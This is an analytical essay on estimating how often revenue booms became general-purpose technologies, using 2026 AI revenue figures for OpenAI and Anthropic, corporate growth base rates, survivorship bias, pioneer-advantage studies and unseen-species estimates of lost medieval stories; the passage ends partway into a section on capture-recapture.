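# How often revenue booms become general-purpose technologies: building a base rate that counts the failures

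## What is being counted, and why the failures go missing

Revenue from artificial intelligence is growing about as fast as the revenue of any company of similar size ever has, and some people treat this as evidence that AI will soon transform the economy. The strength of that evidence depends partly on what share of the technologies whose revenue once grew as AI's is growing now became general-purpose technologies. A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions in the industries using it. Electricity and the computer are the standard examples, though economists apply stricter and looser tests. Being a general-purpose technology is a lower bar than being "transformative AI", which means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

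If one in five revenue booms had produced a general-purpose technology, fast revenue growth alone would imply a 20% chance that AI will become one, and any more confident forecast would need other evidence about AI. Nobody has a complete list of past booms. Economic histories cover the ones that succeeded, but many that failed left little trace, so a share estimated from the cases that come to mind will be too high, by an amount that is hard to determine.

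### AI revenue in 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, receive more than half of what customers pay for generative AI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), published on 27 August by the research group Epoch AI, puts the two companies' combined revenue at $2.1 billion a year at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Revenue about tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and grew another 3.5 times in under eight months of 2026.

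Anthropic's revenue went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, overtaking OpenAI's, which had gone from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. Some of Anthropic's growth may be business that OpenAI would otherwise have had, and adding the two companies' revenues together removes that effect.

All of these figures are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026), drawing on the company's stock-market filing, explains that Anthropic multiplies its usage charges for the last 28 days by 13 and adds a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. OpenAI declines to say how it calculates its own. A growing company's run rate always exceeds its revenue for the past year, and the faster it grows, the wider the gap. A company that triples at a steady pace over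 a year books about 61% of its year-end run rate in that year. *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, by the Chinese journalist 董, relays Bloomberg's reporting that Anthropic booked $4.6 billion in 2025, only about half its advertised year-end run rate of more than $9 billion. The surviving records of older booms mostly give annual sales, so comparing them with today's run rates can make the AI boom look nearly twice as large as it is. Using run rates distorts growth rates much less, as long as the starting and ending figures use the same measure.

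The newest figures are higher, but growth has slowed. Anthropic reported a run rate of about $81 billion for 31 October, 14% more than a month before by Ehsan's calculation. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on anonymous sources, that OpenAI ended November at roughly $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations. The two figures add up to about $131 billion, a quarter more than in August, though the sum mixes dates and accounting methods. At that pace, revenue would about double in a year, which is slow only compared with the previous two years.

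Booked revenue is a steadier measure. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up 47% from the second, after growth of about 144% the quarter before, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, citing an unnamed source, reports that OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the same quarter. Their combined revenue was $27 billion for the quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate. In its filing, Anthropic warns that its run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

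Adding the two companies' revenues is also a problem because both sell some of their services through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, and they record those sales differently. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI, on certain partner sales, records only the share it keeps. The choice depends on whether a company considers itself an agent in the sale or the principal, which controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivery. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor who explains the rule in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

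Switching to the other company's method changes OpenAI's figure much more than Anthropic's. Mills (2026) found in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that OpenAI's $50 billion becomes about $70 billion under Anthropic's method. Using OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's figure by only about 6–10%, according to an Axios source. The combined total is then roughly $125 billion under OpenAI's method and $150 billion under Anthropic's. Investors who tried the conversion concluded that the available information was not enough to do it accurately.

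A spread of that size hardly matters beside a fourfold rise since January, but it can badly distort a time series. News outlets reported $70 billion for OpenAI in September and $50 billion in October, so a plot of the two figures would show revenue falling by more than a quarter in a month when it had not. Such errors are easy to catch while a company's accountants can still be asked, but may be impossible to catch in the sales figures of a trade that died a century ago.

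### Revenue, share prices, investment and publicity

In this report, a revenue boom is a rapid rise in what customers pay for a technology. Most writing about technological booms is instead about financial bubbles or surges of building. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) distinguishes the two. In a financial bubble, such as the one in dot-com shares in the late 1990s, hopes of a rising price pull in more buyers until sentiment turns. In a surge of building, firms race to put up more capacity than anyone yet needs, as American railroads did in the nineteenth century. They borrowed heavily to lay new lines and issued more bonds than investors wanted to buy. Many went bankrupt, and the panic of 1873 followed.

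The two usually go together, as EconoFact notes, but neither needs many paying customers. Many of the dot-com companies that failed had high valuations and little profit. A list of famous bubbles is therefore wrong for this question, because it includes ventures that never sold much and leaves out products that sold very fast without a stock market mania. Publicity is an even worse guide, since it costs so little to produce.

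In AI, chipmakers' profits, revenue from AI software and share prices can move very differently. In December 2025 EconoFact described advanced chipmakers as enormously profitable and the income from using AI software as "quite limited". The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was then around $30 billion, and it has more than quadrupled since. On 4 December 2026 shares of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12% amid the reports about OpenAI's slowdown, although the same reports indicated that OpenAI's customers were paying about as much as they had two months earlier.

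One firm's revenue can be another firm's investment. When a developer buys chips for a data centre, the chipmaker books a sale, but no user has yet paid for any AI. Amazon and Alphabet both hold large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so some of the money they invest comes back to them as cloud spending. Ehsan points out that it is hard to tell how much of that demand would exist without the investment. The payments to count are therefore those made by the people and firms that use the technology, which is why the figures above cover OpenAI and Anthropic but not the chipmaker Nvidia.

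### How forgetting inflates the rate

A base rate is the share of past cases of a given kind, called the reference class, that had a given outcome. Here the reference class is revenue booms, and the outcome is becoming a general-purpose technology. The base rate is therefore the number of booms that produced a general-purpose technology divided by the total number of booms, and the difficulty is in establishing that total.

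Suppose there have been 50 revenue booms, and 10 of them produced general-purpose technologies, so the true base rate is 20%. People remember 9 of the 10 successes, because they still use the technologies, but only 8 of the 40 failures. Someone who carefully collects every boom that anyone remembers will find 17 cases, 9 of them successes, and report a base rate of 53%. All 17 cases are accurate, and the error comes entirely from the 32 missing failures. This is survivorship bias, which arises whenever failures are less likely than successes to get into the data.

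The true odds of success are 10 to 40, or 0.25. A success has a 90% chance of being remembered and a failure a 20% chance, so a success is 4.5 times as likely to get into the collection. Forgetting multiplies the odds by that ratio, giving 0.25 × 4.5 = 1.125, which is the 9 to 8 that the collector found. Dividing by the ratio would recover the true odds, but in practice nobody knows the ratio, and the answer depends heavily on what one assumes it to be.

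| How many times likelier a success is to be remembered than a failure | True base rate behind a remembered 9 in 17 |
|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 53% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 4.5 | 20% |
| 10 | 10% |

Collecting more cases in the same way does not help. If the collector found 170 remembered booms with 90 successes, the margin of error would shrink, but the estimate would still be 53% and would seem more precise than it is. The remembered failures are probably also atypical. People tend to remember the ones that ruined investors or filled newspapers, and to forget a product that sold very well for six years and then quietly stopped selling.

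The remedy is to draw cases from a sampling frame, meaning a list or record, that somebody compiled without knowing how the cases would turn out. A trade directory printed during a boom names the firms that later vanished as well as those that lasted, while a history written fifty years later mostly leaves out the ones that vanished. Such a frame helps only if sales figures survive for the cases on it, and these can be scarce even for companies that still exist. OpenAI is one of the most closely watched companies in the world, yet Epoch AI built its revenue series for the company from executives' statements, press releases and media reports, and grades each data point as "Confident" or "Likely". The series shows growth of 3.2 times a year from the end of 2023 to August 2025.

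### Four choices that any base rate requires

Even with perfect records, the base rate would depend on which booms are counted. You and Bye call it extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue to grow by over 100% a year, so a threshold set there would include few cases and leave a wide margin of error. A lower threshold would add cases, but many of them would be less like AI. Because a fixed dollar sum means different things in different centuries, a share of the economy may be a fairer threshold. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, is around one-thousandth of the world's output. The base rate also depends on whether companies or technologies are counted. Netscape and MySpace each led their markets and then declined while the internet kept growing, so a count of companies would record two failures within a technology that succeeded.

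The base rate also depends on what counts as success. Investor profit is a poor test, since railways spread even though many railroads went bankrupt. Long use is not enough either. The canals of the early nineteenth century carried goods until railroads made them redundant, but whether they ever qualified as a general-purpose technology depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

Whether a boom counts as a failure also depends on how long it is given to succeed. EconoFact observes that railroads and the internet had only a limited effect on overall productivity or profits in the short to medium term, although the returns were eventually large. A ten-year deadline might class both as failures. Without a deadline, no boom can be classed as a failure, because it might still succeed later.

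Finally, some booms are too recent to have an outcome. Statisticians call these censored observations. Suppose that 6 of the 40 non-successes in the invented history are still undecided. Counting them as failures gives the 20% above, leaving them out gives 10 in 44, or 23%, and counting them all as successes gives 16 in 50, or 32%. An analyst who chooses a rule after seeing the results could therefore raise the estimate from 20% to 32% with the same data, so the analyst has to choose the rule beforehand. All three rules exclude AI, because its outcome is what the base rate is used to estimate.

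## How often companies have grown as fast as OpenAI

Published company accounts come closest to a sampling frame that records revenue and includes the failures. Listed American companies have to report their sales every year, and Compustat, a commercial database of these reports, keeps the figures of companies that later went bankrupt. Researchers can use it to calculate what share of companies of a given size grew at a given pace, and so test the premise that AI revenue is growing exceptionally fast. Company accounts do not record whether a product became a general-purpose technology, so they cannot supply the base rate for revenue booms.

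### A forecast without precedent

In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI projected that its sales would grow from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, a 39-fold increase, or 108% a year. In *Bayes and Base Rates* (2026), Mauboussin and Callahan, investment researchers at Morgan Stanley, examined how often companies had grown similarly fast. They had earlier compiled tables of corporate growth by starting size in *The Base Rate Book* (2016), with Darius Majd. For the new paper they took every five-year period between 1950 and 2024 that a US public company began with sales of $2–5 billion, in 2024 dollars, which gave them 18,897 periods from 2,229 companies. Sales grew by 7.0% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points, and no company reached 108%.

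The growth rates include inflation, which makes companies from the 1970s look as if they grew faster than they did. The lack of a match for OpenAI is therefore slightly more striking than it seems. A five-year growth rate also requires sales figures for both the first and the last year, so companies that went bankrupt or were bought by a rival in between drop out. Excluding the bankrupt companies probably raises the average a little, but a few of the acquired ones may have been growing very fast.

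After a good first year, OpenAI's plans look less extreme when measured from a later starting point, but they are still unprecedented. The company expected about $13 billion for 2025 and projected $200 billion for 2030, or growth of 72.7% a year. Mauboussin and Callahan found no match among almost 3,700 periods with starting sales of $10–15 billion, or among more than 16,400 with starting sales of at least $6.5 billion. They also checked Oracle's cloud business, which management forecast would grow from $10 billion to $166 billion in five years, or 75% a year. No company that started with $5.6 billion or more had done that. The oddly precise thresholds of $6.5 billion and $5.6 billion suggest that a company just below each of them did grow that fast. If so, the forecasts lie near the edge of past experience rather than far outside it.

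### The probability of something that has never happened

None of the 18,897 attempts succeeded, but a forecaster cannot use zero as the probability of success. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability as evidence arrives, a probability of zero would stay at zero even if OpenAI were one day from meeting its target. Mauboussin and Callahan mention two conventional alternatives, the rule of three and Laplace's rule, and report that both give a probability below 0.1%.

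If *N* independent attempts have all failed, and each had the same small probability *p* of success, the rule of three gives 3/*N* as a 95% upper limit on *p*. The chance that all *N* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to e^(−*pN*). When *p* equals 3/*N*, that chance is about 5%, and any higher *p* would make it smaller.

Laplace's rule gives a single estimate of *p*. It assumes at first that every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After *s* successes in *N* attempts, the estimate is the average of those values, weighted by their plausibility given the results. This equals (*s* + 1)/(*N* + 2), or 1/(*N* + 2) with no successes. The starting assumption is strange here because it implies, before anyone looks at the data, that a company has a 50% chance of growing at 108% a year. It makes almost no difference with thousands of observations, but it would matter a good deal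 with a few dozen technologies.

Both rules assume independent attempts, but most of these five-year periods are not independent. A company whose sales stayed between $2 billion and $5 billion from 1990 to 1998 supplies one period from 1990 to 1995, another from 1991 to 1996, and so on. Neighbouring periods share four of their five years, so the second adds little new information. On average, each company in the sample supplies more than eight periods.

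| What counts as one attempt | Number of attempts | Upper limit (rule of three) | Estimate (Laplace's rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each five-year period | 18,897 | 0.016% | 0.005% |
| One period in five, to remove most of the overlap | about 3,780 | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| Each company | 2,229 | 0.13% | 0.04% |

The upper limit ranges from about 1 in 6,300 to 1 in 740, depending on how one counts. The higher rate, about 0.14%, is slightly above the 0.1% that Mauboussin and Callahan give. Counting companies is the safer choice, although it may be too cautious for those that stayed in the size range for decades. It may also be too lenient, because companies in the same industry share booms and recessions.

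All of these probabilities are tiny, but unlike a probability of zero, they can rise with evidence. Someone who starts at 0.1% would reach even odds after seeing evidence about a thousand times more likely if OpenAI were going to meet its forecast than if it were not. One good year is unlikely to be evidence that strong, but several together could be. The initial 0.1% is also probably too low for OpenAI, because most companies with sales of $2–5 billion are mature businesses in ordinary industries, and few of them had more than tripled their sales in the previous year.

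### Why a normal curve misleads

Mauboussin and Callahan also express the forecast in standard deviations. It is about 101 percentage points above the average, or roughly 9.5 standard deviations of 10.6 points each. If growth rates followed a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the probability of a result that far from the average would be about one in a billion trillion, which is too small for any sample of companies to justify.

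The researchers warn in a note that growth rates do not follow a normal curve. Most companies cluster more tightly around the average than the curve predicts, but more of them have extreme results. About one in a thousand grew by 55–60% a year, which would be 19 cases in a sample of 18,897 periods. A normal curve with the same average and standard deviation predicts 0.05 cases, which is too low by a factor of nearly 400. That growth range is only about five standard deviations above the average, and the error is larger for more extreme growth.

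A normal curve fits quantities, such as people's heights, that result from many small, independent influences. Extreme sales growth usually has one large cause, such as a merger, a war, a popular new product or a jump in the price of oil. The standard deviation mostly reflects how ordinary companies differ from each other, and gives little information about how often such causes occur. Counting cases is a better way to estimate how often extreme growth happens, even if the count is zero.

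### Lists of the fastest growers

Other researchers have looked instead for the companies that grew fastest. In October 2025 Epoch AI found four US companies that had gone from sales of under $1 billion to over $10 billion within three years. The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws* reports that Epoch AI also found seven in the past fifty years that had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion within ten years. Tesla and Meta were the fastest at seven years, and Google took ten. OpenAI was reportedly planning to achieve the same growth in three or four.

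Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) made a similar comparison for Anthropic. Its examples include the video-calling company Zoom, which roughly quadrupled its revenue during the pandemic, and Google, which grew from about $400 million to $6 billion between 2002 and 2005. Google's growth averaged nearly 150% a year, well above the 108% in OpenAI's forecast. But Google started from a much smaller base, and its growth covered three years rather than five, so a comparison has to fix both the starting size and the period.

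FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company, lists a possible counterexample to the claim that no company has grown as fast as OpenAI forecasts. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, grew its revenue from $1 billion to $100 billion in six years, an average of 115% a year. Mauboussin and Callahan's sample could not include ByteDance because it is neither American nor listed. It also started below their $2 billion threshold, and the six-year average doesn't show whether it matched OpenAI's forecast over any five-year stretch from a larger base. Still, ByteDance came close enough that their finding about US public companies should not be extended to all companies.

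Lists of fast-growing companies cannot give a rate unless they also count the companies that had the same opportunity and did not take it. The Decoder does mention that Moderna, a vaccine maker, and Cheniere Energy, a liquefied natural gas exporter, grew quickly to $10 billion in revenue but have not yet passed $40 billion.

Moderna reported sales of about $0.8 billion in 2020 and $18.5 billion in 2021, as governments bought its Covid-19 vaccine. Few companies have ever grown so fast at that size. The growth came from a single product that met an urgent need, and it ended when that need passed. By 2024 sales had fallen to about $3.2 billion. The messenger RNA technology in the vaccine may find many more uses in medicine, but most of the economy does not use it and has no obvious reason to. Growth rates that compare only the first and last years can hide this kind of boom and collapse. Measured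 that way, Moderna's sales grew by about 42% a year from 2020 to 2024.

Fast adoption is also a weak sign of general usefulness. Mauboussin and Callahan suggest that ChatGPT's rapid spread might justify a higher estimate of OpenAI's chances. In their comparison, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while TikTok took nine months, the internet seven years, mobile phones 16 years and the telephone 75 years. The slower technologies on that list have wider economic uses. Apps spread faster partly because they run on phones and networks that already exist, whereas telephone lines had to be laid first. Many users also pay nothing, as the researchers note, so a large audience may not bring in much revenue.

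### What has happened to the forecast so far

If OpenAI had grown at a steady 108% a year, it would have sold about $16 billion in 2026. Its run rate had passed $40 billion by August, but quarterly revenue is a fairer comparison with a year's sales. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI第二季度营收67亿美元 增速18%远不及对手Anthropic* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, puts OpenAI's revenue at $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second. Adding the third quarter's $10 billion brings the nine-month total to $22.4 billion.

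| Year | Sales at a steady 108% a year | OpenAI's actual sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 2025 | $7.7 billion | about $13 billion |
| 2026 | $16 billion | $22.4 billion by the end of September |
| 2027 | $33 billion | |
| 2028 | $70 billion | |
| 2029 | $145 billion | |

OpenAI's run rate was reportedly $50 billion at the end of November. If it stays near that level, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion and the year's total will be around $35 billion, which would put the company roughly a year ahead of the steady path.

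Part of this lead comes from assuming a constant growth rate, though. Growth usually slows as a company gets larger, so a company on course for its target will tend to be ahead of a constant rate in the early years. OpenAI already expected $13 billion for 2025 when it made the forecast. Reaching $145 billion in 2029 from that base requires growth of 83% a year, which implies about $24 billion for 2026. OpenAI is still ahead of this stricter benchmark by nearly half. It also beat at least one outside forecast, reaching a run rate of $39 billion about a year earlier than FutureSearch expected. In May 2025, FutureSearch had forecast that run rate for the middle of 2027, with an 80% chance that the figure would fall between $11 billion and $70 billion.

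These results can't settle the forecast before 2029, because it covers five years and less than two have passed. From $35 billion, sales would have to grow by another 61% a year for three years. In You and Bye's sketch of how a maturing AI industry might slow down, growth falls from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50% a year, and eventually to the 20–30% of today's large technology companies. If OpenAI doubled its sales in 2027, then added 50% in 2028 and 25% in 2029, they would reach about $131 billion, a tenth below the target. OpenAI could now come close to the forecast even if its growth slowed in the usual way, provided that its sales first doubled once more.

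That doubling is in doubt because the run rate has reportedly been flat for two months, although OpenAI says that its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter. A shortage of cash could also limit growth. Mauboussin and Callahan cited an expected cash outflow of $17 billion for 2026 and thought that OpenAI would almost certainly need a great deal of outside capital. By December, according to a report that Forlini cites, the company was projecting an outflow of $45 billion and struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, though it still had $130 billion on its balance sheet.

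If the stagnation continued and OpenAI sold $50 billion in 2029, it would miss its forecast by about two-thirds. Its sales would still have grown by 68% a year since 2024, which is in the highest band of Mauboussin and Callahan's chart, for growth above 60%. OpenAI's five-year growth would look ordinary only if its sales fell a long way, as Moderna's did.

Anthropic may well become a second extreme case. It booked $4.6 billion in 2025, in the same size range as OpenAI in 2024. Its revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网科技, and $17 billion in the third, so those two quarters brought in about six times as much as all of 2025. The two companies sell similar products to many of the same customers, and both are growing because demand for the technology is growing. Their chances of success were therefore not independent, which makes two such cases at once less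 surprising, and counting them as separate successes would overstate the evidence.

### Companies are not technologies

A technology's revenue is the total revenue of all its sellers, and it can grow much faster than any one seller's. If each firm's sales rise by 30% a year and the number of firms rises by 60%, with new firms as large on average as older ones, total revenue grows by 108% a year (1.3 × 1.6 = 2.08). A search of company accounts would find only firms growing at 30%. The rarity of 108% growth among companies therefore does not show that it is equally rare among technologies.

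The opposite error is also possible, because a company can grow quickly by taking customers from rivals or buying those rivals while total spending on the technology barely moves. Large companies also usually sell many products, so a boom in one can be hidden in total sales. Mauboussin and Callahan face this problem with Oracle, whose cloud business made up 17% of its sales, and note that they are comparing a division with whole firms.

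Company accounts also leave out some failures. A company enters the record when it starts to publish its accounts, usually because it is about to sell shares to the public, so companies that grew fast but failed before then are missing. This probably excludes few American companies with sales of $2–5 billion, because most businesses of that size were listed. But a technology boom often begins with much smaller firms, and if they all failed early, the whole boom could be missing.

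OpenAI is not yet among the US public companies in this record. According to Forlini, it plans to list its shares in 2027. If it collapsed before then, a researcher searching public companies' accounts fifty years from now would miss one of the fastest revenue booms on record.

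## Two studies that put missing cases back

Researchers in other fields have used two methods to deal with records that leave out failures. One is to search for the missing cases in sources written before anyone knew which would fail, as Golder and Tellis (1993) did in *Pioneer Advantage* for companies that were the first to sell a new kind of product. The other is to estimate how many cases have left no trace, as Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022) did in *Forgotten Books* for medieval tales of knights and heroes. Both methods would also work on revenue booms.

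### Searching for dead pioneers

In the 1980s, research on business strategy strongly favoured being first to market. Much of it used two databases. In PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy), companies described their own business units, while ASSESSOR held data on consumer brands. In both, pioneers had an average market share of about 30%, and almost half of the pioneers in PIMS led their markets.

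Golder and Tellis distrusted these figures because both databases included only businesses that survived. Both also relied on one person in each company to say when it entered the market or whether it was early. Employees may not know what happened decades before they joined, and people at a dominant firm may assume that it came first. PIMS asked only whether a business was "one of the pioneers", and 52% of respondents said yes, including some competing in the same market.

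These errors make each other worse. When a pioneer fails and people forget it, a later company often gets the credit for being first. If 5 of 10 pioneers failed and a survey counted a successful follower in place of each, it would find 10 successful pioneers and no failures. That is a larger error than leaving the five markets out, because it counts failures as successes.

To avoid this, Golder and Tellis traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories through 450 magazine articles and 125 books, looking for accounts written soon after the events. They accepted a claim if another source agreed and the writer was well placed to know, had no stake in the answer and had a good reputation. They defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell the product, which was not always the firm that invented it or built the first working model.

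The old sources often contradicted what people remembered. Trommer's Red Letter went on sale 14 years before Miller Lite, which earlier researchers had treated as the first light beer. Chux sold disposable nappies 11 years before Pampers. In 1965 the magazine *Financial World* called Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's, the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains".

| Outcome for pioneers | Earlier databases | Golder and Tellis |
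|---|---|---|
| Failed | none counted | 47% |
| Average market share | about 30% | 10% |
| Led the market | almost half | 11% |

The new rates come from 36 of the 50 categories, in which 17 pioneers had stopped selling the product under their original brand. The other 14 categories, such as flour and soap, were too old for anyone to identify the pioneer. Golder and Tellis think those pioneers have probably failed too. Counting them as failures would give a failure rate of 31 out of 50, or 62%.

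Adding the failures explains only part of the change in market share. The 19 surviving pioneers had an average share of 19%, and counting the 17 failures as zero lowers the average to 10%. The failures therefore account for about 9 of the 20 percentage points between the old figure and the new one. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest mainly to identifying the pioneers correctly. A list of revenue booms could contain the same kind of misidentification if it included a later boom that succeeded in place of an earlier one that failed.

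The study also gives a rough measure of how much fame distorts a sample. In 17 fairly recent categories of consumer goods, which the researchers had not chosen for their pioneers, 53% of the pioneers failed. In seven categories chosen because the supposed pioneer, such as Xerox or Polaroid, was famous, the rate was 29%. The second figure rests on two failures, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. But the difference is in the expected direction, and it appeared even though the famous company often turned out not to have been first.

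The main limitation for a base rate of booms is that Golder and Tellis chose only well-established products. They found failed companies in markets that survived, such as dishwashers and personal computers, but a product that sold well for a few years and then disappeared could not enter their sample. They acknowledge this, and expect that pioneering an unsuccessful product category is even riskier.

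The same kind of search could also find technologies that failed. A researcher could read the business press of 1905 or 1965, list every product whose sales were reportedly soaring, and only then look up what became of each. Someone who already knows the outcomes will more easily notice the names that are still familiar. It would be slow work. Golder and Tellis went through several hundred more articles and about as many books without finding anything they could use, even though they already knew which 50 products they were looking for.

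### A trade directory with the opposite result

Robinson and Min (2002), in *Is the First to Market the First to Fail?*, came to a much more favourable view of pioneers. They compared the pioneer in each of 167 new markets for industrial goods with 267 early followers, the firms that arrived in the first year the pioneer had any competition. After ten years 66% of the pioneers and 48% of the early followers had survived.

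Their source was the *Thomas Register of American Manufacturers*, an annual buying guide that listed firms free of charge. It is close to an ideal sampling frame because its editors recorded each firm while it was in business. By 1999 it covered about 157,000 firms under 63,700 product headings.

The two studies' failure rates for pioneers are compatible. Robinson and Min's figures imply that 34% fail within ten years, and Golder and Tellis found that 47% fail eventually, which can include pioneers that fail after their first ten years. Golder and Tellis also had only 36 cases, so given sampling error alone, the true eventual failure rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 63%.

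The two studies differ much more in whom they compare the pioneers with. Golder and Tellis compared them with "early leaders", the firms with the largest market share when a market began to grow quickly, and found that only 8% of early leaders failed. But a firm has to succeed to become an early leader, so its later survival is not surprising. Robinson and Min included every early follower, whether or not it ever sold much. Their comparison is more useful to someone deciding whether to enter a market first or second, because nobody can choose in advance to be an early leader.

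The choice of starting date also matters, because pioneers have no competitors at first and so survive more easily. When Robinson and Min counted from the year the first follower arrived, the gap in ten-year survival shrank from 18 percentage points to 7. A gap that size could be due to chance, although pioneers still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for factors such as industry growth.

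The markets were different as well. Golder and Tellis studied mostly household products, and counted a firm as a pioneer even if it sold in only one city. The *Thomas Register* left out most purely local businesses, so firms that failed before expanding were less likely to be in it. Its headings were also narrow, with 128 for different types of lights. The first maker of a new type of airport light probably takes a smaller risk than the first maker of a personal computer.

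Min's doctoral thesis, *Order of market entry and survival risk*, tested whether a product's novelty affects the pioneer's survival advantage. Among industrial products that improved on existing ones, the 184 pioneers survived significantly more often than the 298 early followers. Among really new products, the 55 pioneers had no such advantage over the 101 early followers. The finding for really new products is less certain because the sample is smaller, but their markets most resemble a technological boom. A base rate based mainly on incremental products could therefore be a poor guide to AI.

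Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, call the evidence on survival very mixed and dispute some of the market boundaries Golder and Tellis drew. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines, nine years behind 3M's Thermofax, while Lieberman and Montgomery consider it the pioneer of plain-paper copiers. Reclassifying one company changes a failure rate based on 36 cases by less than three percentage points, but narrower boundaries throughout could change it a great deal. Golder and Tellis object that if the boundaries are narrow enough, every market leader is the pioneer of something, and no evidence could count against the idea that pioneers win. Anyone listing booms has to make a similar choice, such as whether to count Thermofax as a boom that failed or as the first years of a copier boom that succeeded.

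Robinson and Min's sample also left out failures that the directory had recorded. Comparing every edition with the next would have taken too long, so they looked for new headings by comparing editions ten or even twenty years apart. A market that appeared in 1962 and was gone by 1968 could be missing from both editions. As they acknowledge, this procedure misses markets that failed quickly, and every market in their sample lasted at least ten years. That may be acceptable in a study of firms, but in a study of booms it would remove many of the failures that the directory was supposed to supply, so the researcher would need to check every edition. The researcher would also need to combine the directory with other records, since the number of firms under a heading is only a rough guide to sales.

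Later work has not solved the problem. Tellis and Golder, in an article for MarketingProfs, describe a history of 66 markets in which pioneers "mostly fail". Lieberman argues in UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* that researchers still have no satisfactory way to account for pioneers that did not survive.

### Estimating how many stories are lost

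Even a thorough search can't find cases that no surviving source mentions. Kestemont and colleagues faced this problem when they wanted to know how many medieval heroic and chivalric stories had been written down but no longer survive in any copy. They counted the surviving manuscripts of such stories in six languages and found 799 stories in 3,648 manuscripts.

Ecologists have a similar problem because forest surveys always miss some rare species. They use unseen-species methods to estimate how many species a survey missed, based on how many it recorded only once or twice. Kestemont and colleagues treated each story as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting.

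The reasoning is that stories with one surviving copy came close to having none. Suppose that every story could expect the same number of surviving copies, λ, and that chance decided how many it actually had. The usual formula for random events of this kind, the Poisson distribution, then gives two ratios. The number of stories with one copy is λ times the number with none, and the number with two copies is λ/2 times the number with one. The second ratio is known, because 326 stories survive in exactly one manuscript and 143 in exactly two. So λ/2 is 143/326, which makes λ about 0.877, and the number of stories with no copies is 326/0.877, or about 372. In general,

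lost stories ≈ (stories with one copy)² / (2 × stories with two copies).

Adding the estimated 372 lost stories to the 799 survivors gives a total of about 1,170, of which 68% survive, with an error range of 63% to 74%. A related calculation suggests that there were once about 40,600 manuscripts, of which only 9% survive. The survival rate is higher for stories because a story survives if even one copy of it does. The 9% is close to an independent estimate of around 7% for ordinary manuscripts in the Holy Roman Empire, which historians made by checking which books in medieval library catalogues still exist.

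In reality, some stories were more likely to survive than others. Scribes copied the most popular ones again and again, but this does not by itself distort the estimate, because the formula leaves out stories with three or more surviving copies. If the rare stories also differed in their chance of surviving, however, the lost ones were on average rarer than those with one surviving copy, and the formula gives too low a number. Kestemont and colleagues therefore describe their estimate of the losses as a minimum.

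Their figures for each language show how large the shortfall can be.

| Language | Surviving stories | Estimated lost stories | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 188 | 44 | 81% |
| German | 128 | 34 | 79% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 34 | 77% |
| French | 222 | 193 | 54% |
| Dutch | 75 | 77 | 49% |
| English | 69 | 110 | 39% |
| Sum of the six | 799 | 492 | 62% |
| All languages in one calculation | 799 | 372 | 68% |

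The estimate from the same manuscripts is 492 lost stories when each language is calculated separately, but only 372 when all six are pooled. The pooled estimate is about a quarter lower because it mixes Irish stories, most of which survive, with English stories, most of which don't. Even 492 is probably too low, since stories in the same language also differed in popularity.

Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025), in *On the Transmission of Texts*, also find heavy losses, using a different method. They object that Kestemont and colleagues treat manuscripts from very different dates as equivalent, although scribes were copying some while others were being destroyed. They simulated 500 years of copying and loss, and looked for rates that would produce traditions like those that survive. For French chivalric literature, they estimate that up to 60% of texts and 99% of manuscripts are lost,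 compared with Kestemont and colleagues' 46% and 95%. They regard the results as consistent, which is reasonable if the earlier figures are minimums. Still, with 222 surviving stories, a 46% loss implies about 415 originals, and a 60% loss implies 555.

Musicologists have since borrowed the method. *Knowing when to stop* (2025) applies it to Gregorian chant to estimate how much a catalogue is still missing. Someone collecting booms could do the same by counting how many sources mention each one. If most booms appeared in only one source, many others would probably be missing, and it would be worth reading further.

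### Estimating missing booms from two lists

With just two sources, there is a simpler method called capture-recapture, which biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch a second batch. If 40% of the second batch have marks, the first batch probably contained about 40% of all the fish.

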